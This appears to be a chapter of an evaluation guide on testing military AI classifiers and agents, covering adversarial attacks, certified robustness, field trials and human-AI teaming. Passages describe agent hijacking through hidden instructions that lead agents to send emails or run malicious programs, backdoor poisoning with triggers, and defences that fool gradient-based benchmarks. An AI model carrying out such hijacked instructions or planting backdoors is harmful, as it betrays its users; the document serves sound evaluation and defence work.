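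According to the FAQ in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, adaptive tests are valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, whereas a fixed set of attacks can estimate robustness accurately if the leaderboard restricts the models it accepts. RobustBench therefore excludes models that make random choices or run an optimisation loop when they classify an image, because such features tend to obstruct gradient attacks without making the model more robust. This approach is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a supplier's product may well have features that the leaderboard would not accept.

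### High AutoAttack scores without robustness

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) show how wrong an AutoAttack score can be in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small noise-removing network in front of an ordinary image classifier that had no resistance to attack. They trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, in very small steps and for at most one pass through the data. It learned to pass each image on almost unchanged.

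One such classifier was 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 88% accurate under standard PGD. Without the front end, the same classifier's accuracy had fallen to 0% under PGD. With the front end, AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy only to 75%, but its Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 1%. The full AutoAttack package would therefore have shown that this model was not robust.

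Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and had the system choose one at random for each query. The random choice confused the Square Attack, because the score could change between queries even if the image didn't. Their adaptive attack ignored the front end when calculating gradients. The best results of these random combinations were:

| Dataset | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | Best on RobustBench at the time |
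|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 74% | 5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

The AutoAttack figures come from 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet, so they have margins of error of 5 to 9 points and don't prove that these models beat the record. But the gap between AutoAttack and the adaptive attack is far too large for sampling error to explain. The gap was even larger for a classifier that had some adversarial training, whose accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the adaptive attack.

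These results don't undermine the RobustBench ranking, because the models would not have been eligible for it. AutoAttack can also work on models that use randomness. When Boytsov and colleagues used it on random combinations of three different adversarially trained networks with no front end, accuracy was slightly lower than when they used PGD on the separate networks, as expected from a strong attack.

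Evaluators who run AutoAttack without checking whether it suits their model can get misleading results. When the package detects a model with random outputs, it prints an easily missed warning suggesting a version that uses only gradient attacks, which gradient masking defeats. A model can also be random by accident. Many networks switch off some units at random during training, and this continues during the test if an engineer forgets to take the model out of training mode.

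Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe a form of masking that is harder to notice, which they call *Imbalanced Gradients*. The loss in many attacks has two parts, one that lowers the output for the right class and one that raises the output for a wrong class. If the gradient of one part is much larger, it can lead the search in a poor direction without producing the usual signs of masking. Six of the 17 models they examined had this problem, and an attack that handled the two parts separately reduced those models' accuracy to more than 2 points below what the best single attack achieved. That error is small compared with the one Boytsov and colleagues found, but it is enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

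### Checks on a robustness evaluation

Evaluators can find many faulty attacks by checking whether the results fit together. Carlini and colleagues recommend these checks among others:

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Allow very large changes | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack has a fault, or the model masks its gradients |
| Increase the limit gradually | Accuracy never rises | The attack has a fault |
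| Compare many steps with one | Many steps do better | The step size is wrong, or the code has an error |
| Compare white-box with black-box | White-box does better | The model masks its gradients |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy stays about the same | The search stopped too early |
| Try thousands of random changes | They fool the model less often than a white-box attack does | The white-box attack is weak |

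The first check is for impossible results. An attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn every image into the same plain grey. The model then has to give the same answer for all of them, so on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it can't be right more than 10% of the time. With the full range, the attacker can replace a launcher tile with an empty one, so any remaining recall means the attack isn't working. Boytsov and colleagues found this sign in their own models, whose accuracy stayed above zero even when the attack could change pixels by any amount.

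Giving an attack more computation should eventually stop improving it, but nobody can say in advance when. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on images like those in CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but in some cases researchers have needed a million.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is often the most revealing test. A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never be much more successful. Boytsov and colleagues found that white-box attacks were stronger, as expected, on ordinary adversarially trained models. For instance, a ResNet-50 kept 53% accuracy under PGD with true gradients and 62% when the attacker had to estimate the gradients from queries.

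Suppose a supplier delivers a hardened version of the invented launcher classifier and reports a recall of 78% under attack, with a limit of 8 levels per pixel. The unit had asked for at least 60%. The evaluators run their own attacks on 500 launcher tiles:

| Attack | Limit | Tiles still found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 450 | 90% |
| 10,000 random changes per tile | 8 levels | 440 | 88% |
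| One gradient step | 8 levels | 420 | 84% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8 levels | 390 | 78% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8 levels | 390 | 78% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Full range | 0 | 0% |
| Score-based queries | 8 levels | 205 | 41% |

Most of the checks pass. PGD does better than a single step and much better than random changes, doubling the steps makes no difference, and recall falls to zero when the limit is removed. But the query attack, which uses less information, hides 245 of the launchers that the classifier had found, while PGD hides only 60. The model is almost certainly masking its gradients, so PGD gets stuck and stops improving before it finds all the changes that would hide a launcher.

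The evaluators then compare the two attacks tile by tile. The query attack hid 50 of the 60 launchers that PGD hid. Together, the two attacks hid 255 launchers, which leaves 195 of the 500 still detected, so recall under attack is at most 39%. This is already too low for the supplier's claim to meet the unit's requirement.

The 95% confidence interval for 390 tiles out of 500 is 74% to 81%. It would not have revealed the problem, because it accounts for chance variation in which launchers were in the test, not for attacks that nobody tried.

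The evaluators next ask the supplier how the system works and learn that a network removes noise from each tile before it reaches the classifier. They make adversarial examples for the classifier alone, run them through the whole system, and find that it detects only 30 of the 500 launchers. The report should give recall under attack as "at most 6%", with the threat model and a list of the attacks. Even if the query attack had done no better than PGD, the evaluators should have asked about the design, because Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence can pass every check on their list.

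## What an adversarial robustness score leaves out

For some models, evaluators can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, which researchers call certified robustness. This is better evidence than a failed attack, which can't prove that a model is robust, but the proof covers only the changes it was written for. A launcher crew can use nets and decoys to make changes that the proof doesn't cover.

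### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard guarantee for a method that works with almost any classifier. For the invented launcher classifier, it would work as follows:

1. Make copies of a tile and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
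2. Run the classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
3. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that answer. From the count, calculate *p*, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets it.
4. If *p* is above 0.5, certify the answer against every change whose L2 size is less than the radius *R*. Otherwise, abstain.

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. With more than two classes, a tighter version is *R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)), where *q* is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common answer.

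The guarantee holds because the noise is much larger than the change it protects against. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that a change of a given size would affect most, and showed that even for that classifier the leading answer's share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − size/*σ*). In the example, a change of size 1.0 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, so "launcher" would still be the leading answer. The guarantee ends at size 1.16, where the share could fall to 50%.

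Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the required size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a smoothed classifier had a certified recall of 45% and a recall of 60% under the best known attack of the same size, its recall under the worst possible attack of that size would lie between the two.

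### What the guarantee costs

These were some of Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger radius requires more noise, which hides more of the picture. *Beyond Classification* (2025) measured how this lowers performance for a method that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images. With a lot of noise, accuracy on unattacked photographs fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, and the score for outlining objects fell from 79.3 to 61.3. Both barely fell when the method added only a little noise.

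Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that speed, evaluators could certify 500 launcher tiles in about 15 hours on one graphics card, but a day's 100,000 tiles would take 127 days. Prediction without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the smoothed model abstained on 12% of images at that setting, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can force the model to abstain with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. If the unit sends every abstention to an analyst, the enemy could use this to fill the analyst's queue.

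Newer methods have reduced some of these drawbacks. Smoothing used to require a classifier trained on noisy images, but a diffusion model can now clean the noisy copies first, so developers can use an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cleaning leaves errors that make the classifier less accurate, and that training the classifier on the worst of these errors improves certified accuracy.

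The cleaning can also be slow. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method needed 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image. The paper's model cleans and classifies in one step. It raised certified accuracy by an average of 5.3 points over an earlier diffusion method, using about 1/85 of the computation.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was 81.0% for changes whose absolute values add up to at most 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. Certification was also nearly ten times faster because the method treats the network as approximately linear near each image. A buyer should therefore ask whether the guarantee covers the real network or only the approximation.

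### What a certificate does not cover

A radius is hard to interpret until it is converted into pixel changes. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over the 250,000 pixels of the invented launcher tile alters each pixel by only 0.6 of a level.

The attacks in the previous section could change every pixel by 8 levels, a change with an L2 size of 15.7. A certificate with a radius of 1.16 therefore doesn't cover those attacks. To certify a radius of 15.7 with *p* at 0.99, the developers would need noise with a standard deviation nearly seven times the whole brightness range. Larger images can tolerate more noise, but probably not that much when the launcher takes up a small part of the tile.

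Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. A classifier that answered "no launcher" to everything would be certified on every tile. If a crew has disguised its launcher well enough to fool the classifier, the wrong answer may also have a large certified radius. They add that certificates don't cover rotated images or hidden behaviour planted during training, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

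The objection about wrong answers is strong against showing certificates to operators, who don't know the right answer, but weaker against using them in tests, where evaluators know the right answer and count only correct ones. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the view that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users careless about other defences. Evaluators can reduce that risk by reporting the radius in pixels and listing the attacks the certificate doesn't cover.

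A low certified score doesn't prove that a model is weak either. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates with attacks on software that detects intruders in network traffic. The share of correct answers that survived the attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than certified accuracy. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious certificate based on only 200 noisy copies of each input. But the attacks were built on a substitute model, so stronger attacks might have narrowed the gap. The surviving share also leaves out cases the model already got wrong, which certified accuracy normally counts as failures.

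### Nets, decoys and poisoned data

Real adversaries often make large changes to a small part of the scene. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would have read it correctly. A net over a launcher might change 400 of the tile's pixels, or 0.16% of them, by 100 levels each, for an L2 size of 7.8. A test that limits each pixel's change to 8 levels, or the L2 size to less than 7.8, would never include that net. The same test would let the attacker make slight changes to pixels showing bare ground 100 metres from the launcher, which no crew could reproduce on the ground with that precision.

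A decoy adds something that looks like a launcher to an empty tile, so it lowers precision instead of recall. Suppose the invented classifier runs at its stricter threshold, where it finds 70 launchers a day and raises 100 false alarms. If the enemy puts out 300 decoys on separate tiles and the classifier flags 70% of them, it will raise 210 more false alarms, and precision will fall from 41% to 18%.

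Poisoning happens before the model is used, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. The attacker can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. A poisoned launcher classifier might find 90% of ordinary launchers and none with a certain marking on the roof. Its recall would be 90% on an ordinary test set of any size, because none of the launchers in the set would have the marking. Robustness tests that limit how much an attack can change the pixels would probably miss the backdoor too, if adding the marking takes a larger change than the limit allows. Evaluators need records of where the training data came from and who could change it, as well as new test images from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

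Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight places where an adversary could interfere with a battlefield system, including the sensors, the link from sensor to database, the stored data and the model itself. A pixel test covers only the image that reaches the finished model.

Norm-bounded tests, which limit the size of the change, are still worth running. Two laboratories can apply the same limit to the same images and compare results, which is hard with nets in a field. The tests also need no vehicles or range time, so developers can repeat them after every retraining. Cullen and colleagues note that the attacks are easy to construct and apply to many kinds of system. If changes of 2 levels per pixel hide most launchers, evaluators learn before paying for a field trial that the classifier relies on features that have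 little to do with launchers. A good score is less informative, because it doesn't show how a net would affect the classifier.

### Testing disguises in the field

A physical test needs to vary the conditions that change how the disguise looks to the sensor, such as distance, angle and lighting. It also needs a control. If a patterned net hides a launcher, evaluators have to know whether the pattern fooled the classifier or the net simply covered the vehicle. They can find out by photographing the same launchers uncovered, under a plain net and under the patterned one. Invented results for the launcher classifier might look like this:

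| View and sun | Uncovered | Plain net | Patterned net |
|---|---|---|---|
| From directly above, high sun | 94% | 80% | 30% |
| From directly above, low sun | 90% | 76% | 62% |
| From 30 degrees, high sun | 88% | 74% | 68% |

The pattern lowers recall by 50 points more than a plain net does in the first row, but by only 14 and 6 points more in the others. A demonstration from directly above at noon would therefore greatly overstate how well the pattern works in general. The average over the three rows could also mislead, because many imaging satellites pass over at about the same time each day. If this satellite always passed directly overhead at noon, the 30% would be the relevant figure. The other rows would matter more for ordinary drones, which approach from many directions. For drones, the table would also need rows for different distances, because fine detail in a pattern blurs as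 the camera moves away.

There is little public evidence on adversarial robustness in military conditions. DARPA's *SABER* says that researchers have typically tested attacks under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, and that the operational risks remain "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that in most demonstrations the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Attacks could therefore be less effective in the field, where dust and movement interfere, but an enemy could also combine them with jamming or a cyberattack, which laboratory tests rarely include.

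The earlier of DARPA's two programmes on the problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and set out to build defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* criticises existing evaluations for "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security" and describes a testbed that uses whole scenarios instead. According to DARPA (2021), the testbed, Armory, lets researchers alter a scenario and check that a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks. GARD also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world.

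GARD was due to end in fiscal year 2024, and some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, as saying the programme had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. He gave no figures, so a buyer can't tell how often those defences work. The public tools are more useful because evaluators can run them on their own models.

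SABER, which DARPA launched in 2025, attacks complete systems and measures what happens to the mission. One planned exercise tests a self-driving ground vehicle by its average speed, and another tests a drone by how often it completes a reconnaissance or strike mission. If *N* is performance under attack and *B* is performance without it, then *P* = *N*/*B*. A vehicle that slows from 20 to 8 km/h has a *P* of 0.4. DARPA combines this with the attack's time *T* and cost *C*, both scaled to a common range, to score the attacking team:

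*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

The weights *θ* add up to 1, and this *R* is unrelated to the certified radius. The programme aims to raise *R* to 10%, 20% and then 40% above its starting value in successive experiments.

The score suits DARPA's purpose of building a better attacking team, but it is less informative to a commander than *P*. Suppose all three weights are equal, *P* is 0.4, *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.6, so *R* is 2. If the team halves its preparation time, *R* rises to 2.4, which meets the 20% target, although the attack does no more damage. The drone exercise also needs a clearer definition of *N*. Bastian's slides list it as the mission failure rate. Taken literally, that means a more damaging attack would lower the score. The success rate under attack would fit the formula better.

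Results may take a while. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests. Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

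### From a robustness score to a mission estimate

Once evaluators have measured recall on realistically disguised launchers, they can estimate how many the unit will find. Suppose recall is 90% on ordinary launchers and 20% on disguised ones. If a share *s* of the launchers is disguised:

overall recall = 90% − 70% × *s*

When one launcher in ten is disguised, the classifier finds 83 out of 100, which just meets the commander's pass mark. When all are disguised, it finds 20. With the analysts and the fast response from the earlier example, the unit would reach about 50 launchers in the first case and 12 in the second.

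This is the same weighted average that gave recall in a snowy campaign, but the enemy chooses *s*, whereas a weather forecast is a reasonable guide to snow. Crews may have disguised only a tenth of their launchers last year because nobody was searching for them with a classifier. Once crews start losing uncovered launchers, they have a reason to cover the rest, so a successful classifier can make its test results out of date.

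The enemy's response can also change whether an ordinary model or a hardened one performs better. If the hardened version finds 80% of ordinary launchers and 50% of disguised ones, it would find 77% of the launchers in last year's records, compared with 83% for the original. If the crews respond by disguising every launcher, the hardened version finds 50% and the original finds 20%. A commander who expects the enemy to adapt should probably choose the hardened version and accept finding slightly fewer launchers for now.

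Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic, because using a disguise also hinders the enemy. A crew that needs an hour to put up and remove its nets will fire less often, and the unit may count that as a partial success. Evaluators can ask people who know the enemy's equipment how many nets it has and how long they take to use. The answers give a range for *s* based on what the enemy could do, which is safer than a single figure based on its past behavior.

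The previous section's 6% recall under pixel attack can't replace the 20% in this calculation, because the crews can't edit the image file.

### Attack success rates for language models

For systems built on language models, evaluators usually report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. Some of these systems are agents, which read material and take actions such as sending email. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

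A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Attempts often aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If one attack in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average success rate is again 1%, but repeating any one attack gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed sooner than the formula predicts. If the defender blocks an attacker after the third attempt, the predicted chance of success over a hundred attempts doesn't apply.

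The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, measured the effects of better attacks and more attempts. NIST's *Technical Blog* (2025) describes tests on agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where the agent has a legitimate task and meets hidden instructions while doing it. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

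The 11% therefore mostly reflected the age of the attacks. The testers used held-back tasks, so the rise can't be explained by attacks that worked only on the tasks they were written for. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model is now two years old, so neither figure describes current systems, but the method applies to them just as well.

In a separate test with five malicious tasks, NIST tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Differences between tasks could explain the shortfall. For example, if four tasks each had a 71% chance per attempt and the fifth never worked, the average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25.

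Another reason NIST recommends reporting each task separately is that the tasks differ greatly in the harm they do. One made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, and another made it download and run a malicious program. An average counts these equally. A rare successful attack that steals a user's largest files may matter more than a hundred harmless emails, so a buyer should look at the rates for the worst outcomes first.

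### Comparing attack success rates

Two suppliers can publish very different rates for equally secure systems. The table shows how one invented agent could score, depending on how the testers count:

| Method | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Old attacks, one attempt each | 2% |
| The same attacks, 25 independent attempts each, counting any success | 40% |
| Old attacks, one attempt each, with a judge that wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes | 7% |
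| New attacks designed for this agent, one attempt each | 30% |

The judge is the person or software that decides whether an attack worked. Its mistakes matter most when real successes are rare, for the same reason that false alarms outnumber correct alerts when launchers are rare. In the third row, about five of every seven reported successes are mistakes. A judge that checks whether the email left the outbox is more reliable than one that decides whether the agent's reply sounds compliant. Even automatic checks can be faulty, and NIST had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them. Results from before and after such a fix may not be comparable.

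The choice of attacks can also favour one model. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A more robust model may therefore score well because the evaluators' attacks were developed against a weaker one.

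"At least one success" is also a poor basis for comparing models. The contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, so the phrase could describe a model that failed once or one that failed a thousand times. NIST reports that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and that more capable models weren't consistently safer.

A buyer comparing two agents should have the same team attack both, using the same tasks, judge and number of attempts, with equal time to design new attacks for each. The report should give the attack success rate for each task after one attempt and after as many attempts as a real attacker could make. An attacker could easily make hundreds of attempts if the agent reads 500 outside documents a day and nobody checks them.

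## Testing the system with its operators on the mission

A better classifier may not help a unit reach more launchers, because the result also depends on what the analysts do with the alerts. Suppose analysts working without software find 60 of 100 launchers. Hypothetical classifier A finds 70, but the analysts already find 55 of those, so it adds at most 15. Hypothetical classifier B finds only 50, but 25 of those are under nets and are missed by the analysts. Analysts who accept every correct alert would find 75 launchers with A and 85 with B, although A has much higher recall.

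That assumes the analysts keep searching as carefully as before. People often rely too heavily on an automated system, which researchers call automation bias. They may accept its wrong alerts, or stop looking where it gives no alert. If the analysts with classifier A opened only the tiles it flagged, they would find at most 70 launchers instead of 75.

Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect. Operators who learn that most alerts are wrong develop alarm fatigue and start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly. At its stricter threshold, the invented launcher classifier from the earlier sections finds 70 launchers a day, and 41% of its alerts are correct. At the looser threshold it finds 90, but only 8% of its alerts are correct. If analysts recognise 80% of the correct alerts in the first case and 50% in the second, they will report 56 launchers a day at the stricter threshold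 and 45 at the looser one, even if they have time to open every alert.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

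A later analysis by the same team covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The overall pattern was the same:

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

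On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two working alone would have outperformed the combination. Which row matters depends on the buyer's options. If law or policy requires an analyst to approve every report, the unit can't use the model alone, so the first row is the relevant one. The second row is still a warning that the analysts may be discarding some of the model's correct answers.

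Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either partner alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). There were losses on tasks in which people chose between fixed options and gains on tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image. However, only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

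One experiment in the analysis shows how this can happen. The participants used the same interface for each task, with an AI that was 73% accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. We can estimate how well people judged this if we assume that they and the AI made mistakes independently, and that people only chose between their own answer and the AI's. Under these assumptions, when exactly one of the two answers was right, people chose it about 86% of the time with the birds and about 60% of the time with the reviews. Always agreeing with the AI on those reviews would have given the right answer 69% of the time.

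Searching satellite images for launchers is a choice between fixed options, so if the classifier is better than the unit's analysts, the unit has some reason to expect a loss from combining them. Dividing the work may help, for example by having the classifier search open desert alone while analysts search the forest, where it does badly. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis used a division fixed in advance, too few to show a benefit, but the 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis it was associated with larger gains over people working alone.

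Both findings compare experiments that differ in many other ways, so neither proves a cause. The 2026 figure for the better of the two partners is also based on only 171 results, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with the researchers checking 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses picked the better partner after seeing the scores, which gives that partner a slight advantage from luck. The pattern is still impressively consistent, but most participants did short tasks in a laboratory, and the results varied too much to predict how a particular unit will do with a particular system.

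### Designing a mission trial

To find that out, evaluators need crews to carry out the same missions with and without the system. On the missions without it, crews should work as the unit does today, with its existing software, because that is what the unit will keep if it rejects the new system.

A crew can't simply repeat a mission, since it would remember where the launchers were. Instead, the evaluators can prepare two missions with similar terrain, weather and numbers of launchers, and give each crew one with the system and one without. With eight crews, the schedule might be:

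| Crews | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Mission A with the system | Mission B without |
| 3 and 4 | Mission A without | Mission B with the system |
| 5 and 6 | Mission B with the system | Mission A without |
| 7 and 8 | Mission B without | Mission A with the system |

The evaluators should draw lots to decide which crews go in which row. If crews could choose, the keenest might use the system on the easier mission. The schedule also balances practice, because crews use the system equally often in the first and second runs. But it can't remove everything crews carry over from one run to the next. If using the system teaches a crew where launchers tend to be hidden, that crew will also do better without it afterwards, and the trial will understate the benefit. Where this seems likely, each crew should work only with the system or only without it, which requires more crews.

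Suppose each mission has ten launchers and the crews reach these numbers in time:

| Crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| With | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5.5 |

The average gain is 1.5 launchers, and the eight differences give a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.5. If 16 separate crews had produced the same numbers, the interval would be −0.5 to 3.5, because differences in skill between crews would add to the uncertainty. The sample size is eight crews, not 160 launchers, because the results for all the launchers in one run depend on the same people.

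This invented trial is good evidence that the system helps but weak evidence that the unit will meet the commander's target of reaching half of the launchers. The average with the system is 5.5 out of ten, but its interval runs from 4.0 to 7.0, which extends below the target of five. The evaluators would need more crews or a larger effect to show that the unit meets the target.

The conditions of the trial matter as much as the schedule:

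- The operators should be the soldiers who will do the job, with the training they will really get. The supplier's engineers know too well when to distrust the software.
- The workload should include full shifts, other duties and alerts from other sensors. Launchers should be as rare as they are in the field, because an analyst who expects one in every third tile will look harder than one who sees a launcher once a day.
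- A live opposing side should be free to move, hide and put out decoys. It shouldn't know which crews have the system, or it may behave differently against them and spoil the comparison. Further runs in which it does know will show how much of the benefit is left once an enemy adapts.

For each run, evaluators should record how many launchers were reached in time, the time from image to decision, the wrong objects that crews reported or engaged, and the harm to bystanders, measured using mock civilian sites near the targets. They should set a limit on harm that applies however many launchers are reached, and name the main outcome beforehand. Otherwise, a supplier whose system saves ten minutes but finds no more launchers will be tempted to present speed as the main result.

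Small trials provide little evidence about rare harm. If none of the eight crews hit a mock civilian site while using the system, crews could still hit one in as many as 31% of missions. Evaluators can get more evidence by including many such sites in each mission and by running more missions in simulation.

Simulation can replace most of the expensive equipment. Crews can work on recorded images that arrive at the normal rate, and a computer can calculate whether the response would have reached the launcher before it moved. Nobody is hurt when a crew makes a terrible mistake, so evaluators can stage the situations in which one is most likely. But artificial images may be easier or harder for the classifier than real ones, and recorded images can't include an opponent who reacts. Simulated operators can't replace real ones, because the trial is meant to discover how real operators behave.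 If evaluators ran a few missions both live and in simulation, they could compare the results to judge how far to trust the other simulated missions.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Medicine has published more evidence of this kind than the armed forces have. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI was used to set how many radiologists read each examination and to help them detect cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI software was Transpara 1.7.0, according to Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive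 AI May Have an Impact* (2026).

In the early results, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had 29% more cancers detected, without more false positives, as AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports. Those results did not show whether finding more cancers at screening leaves fewer to appear later.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, according to HealthDay (2026). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Epocrates.

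MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and it showed that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. But ecancer announced that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 35% fewer with AI to almost 20% more. The 12% is a reasonable best estimate, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

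The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because around two-thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to treatment with no benefit. Others may have been dangerous cancers found early. Encouragingly, Hall reports that invasive interval cancers were 16% less common in the AI group.

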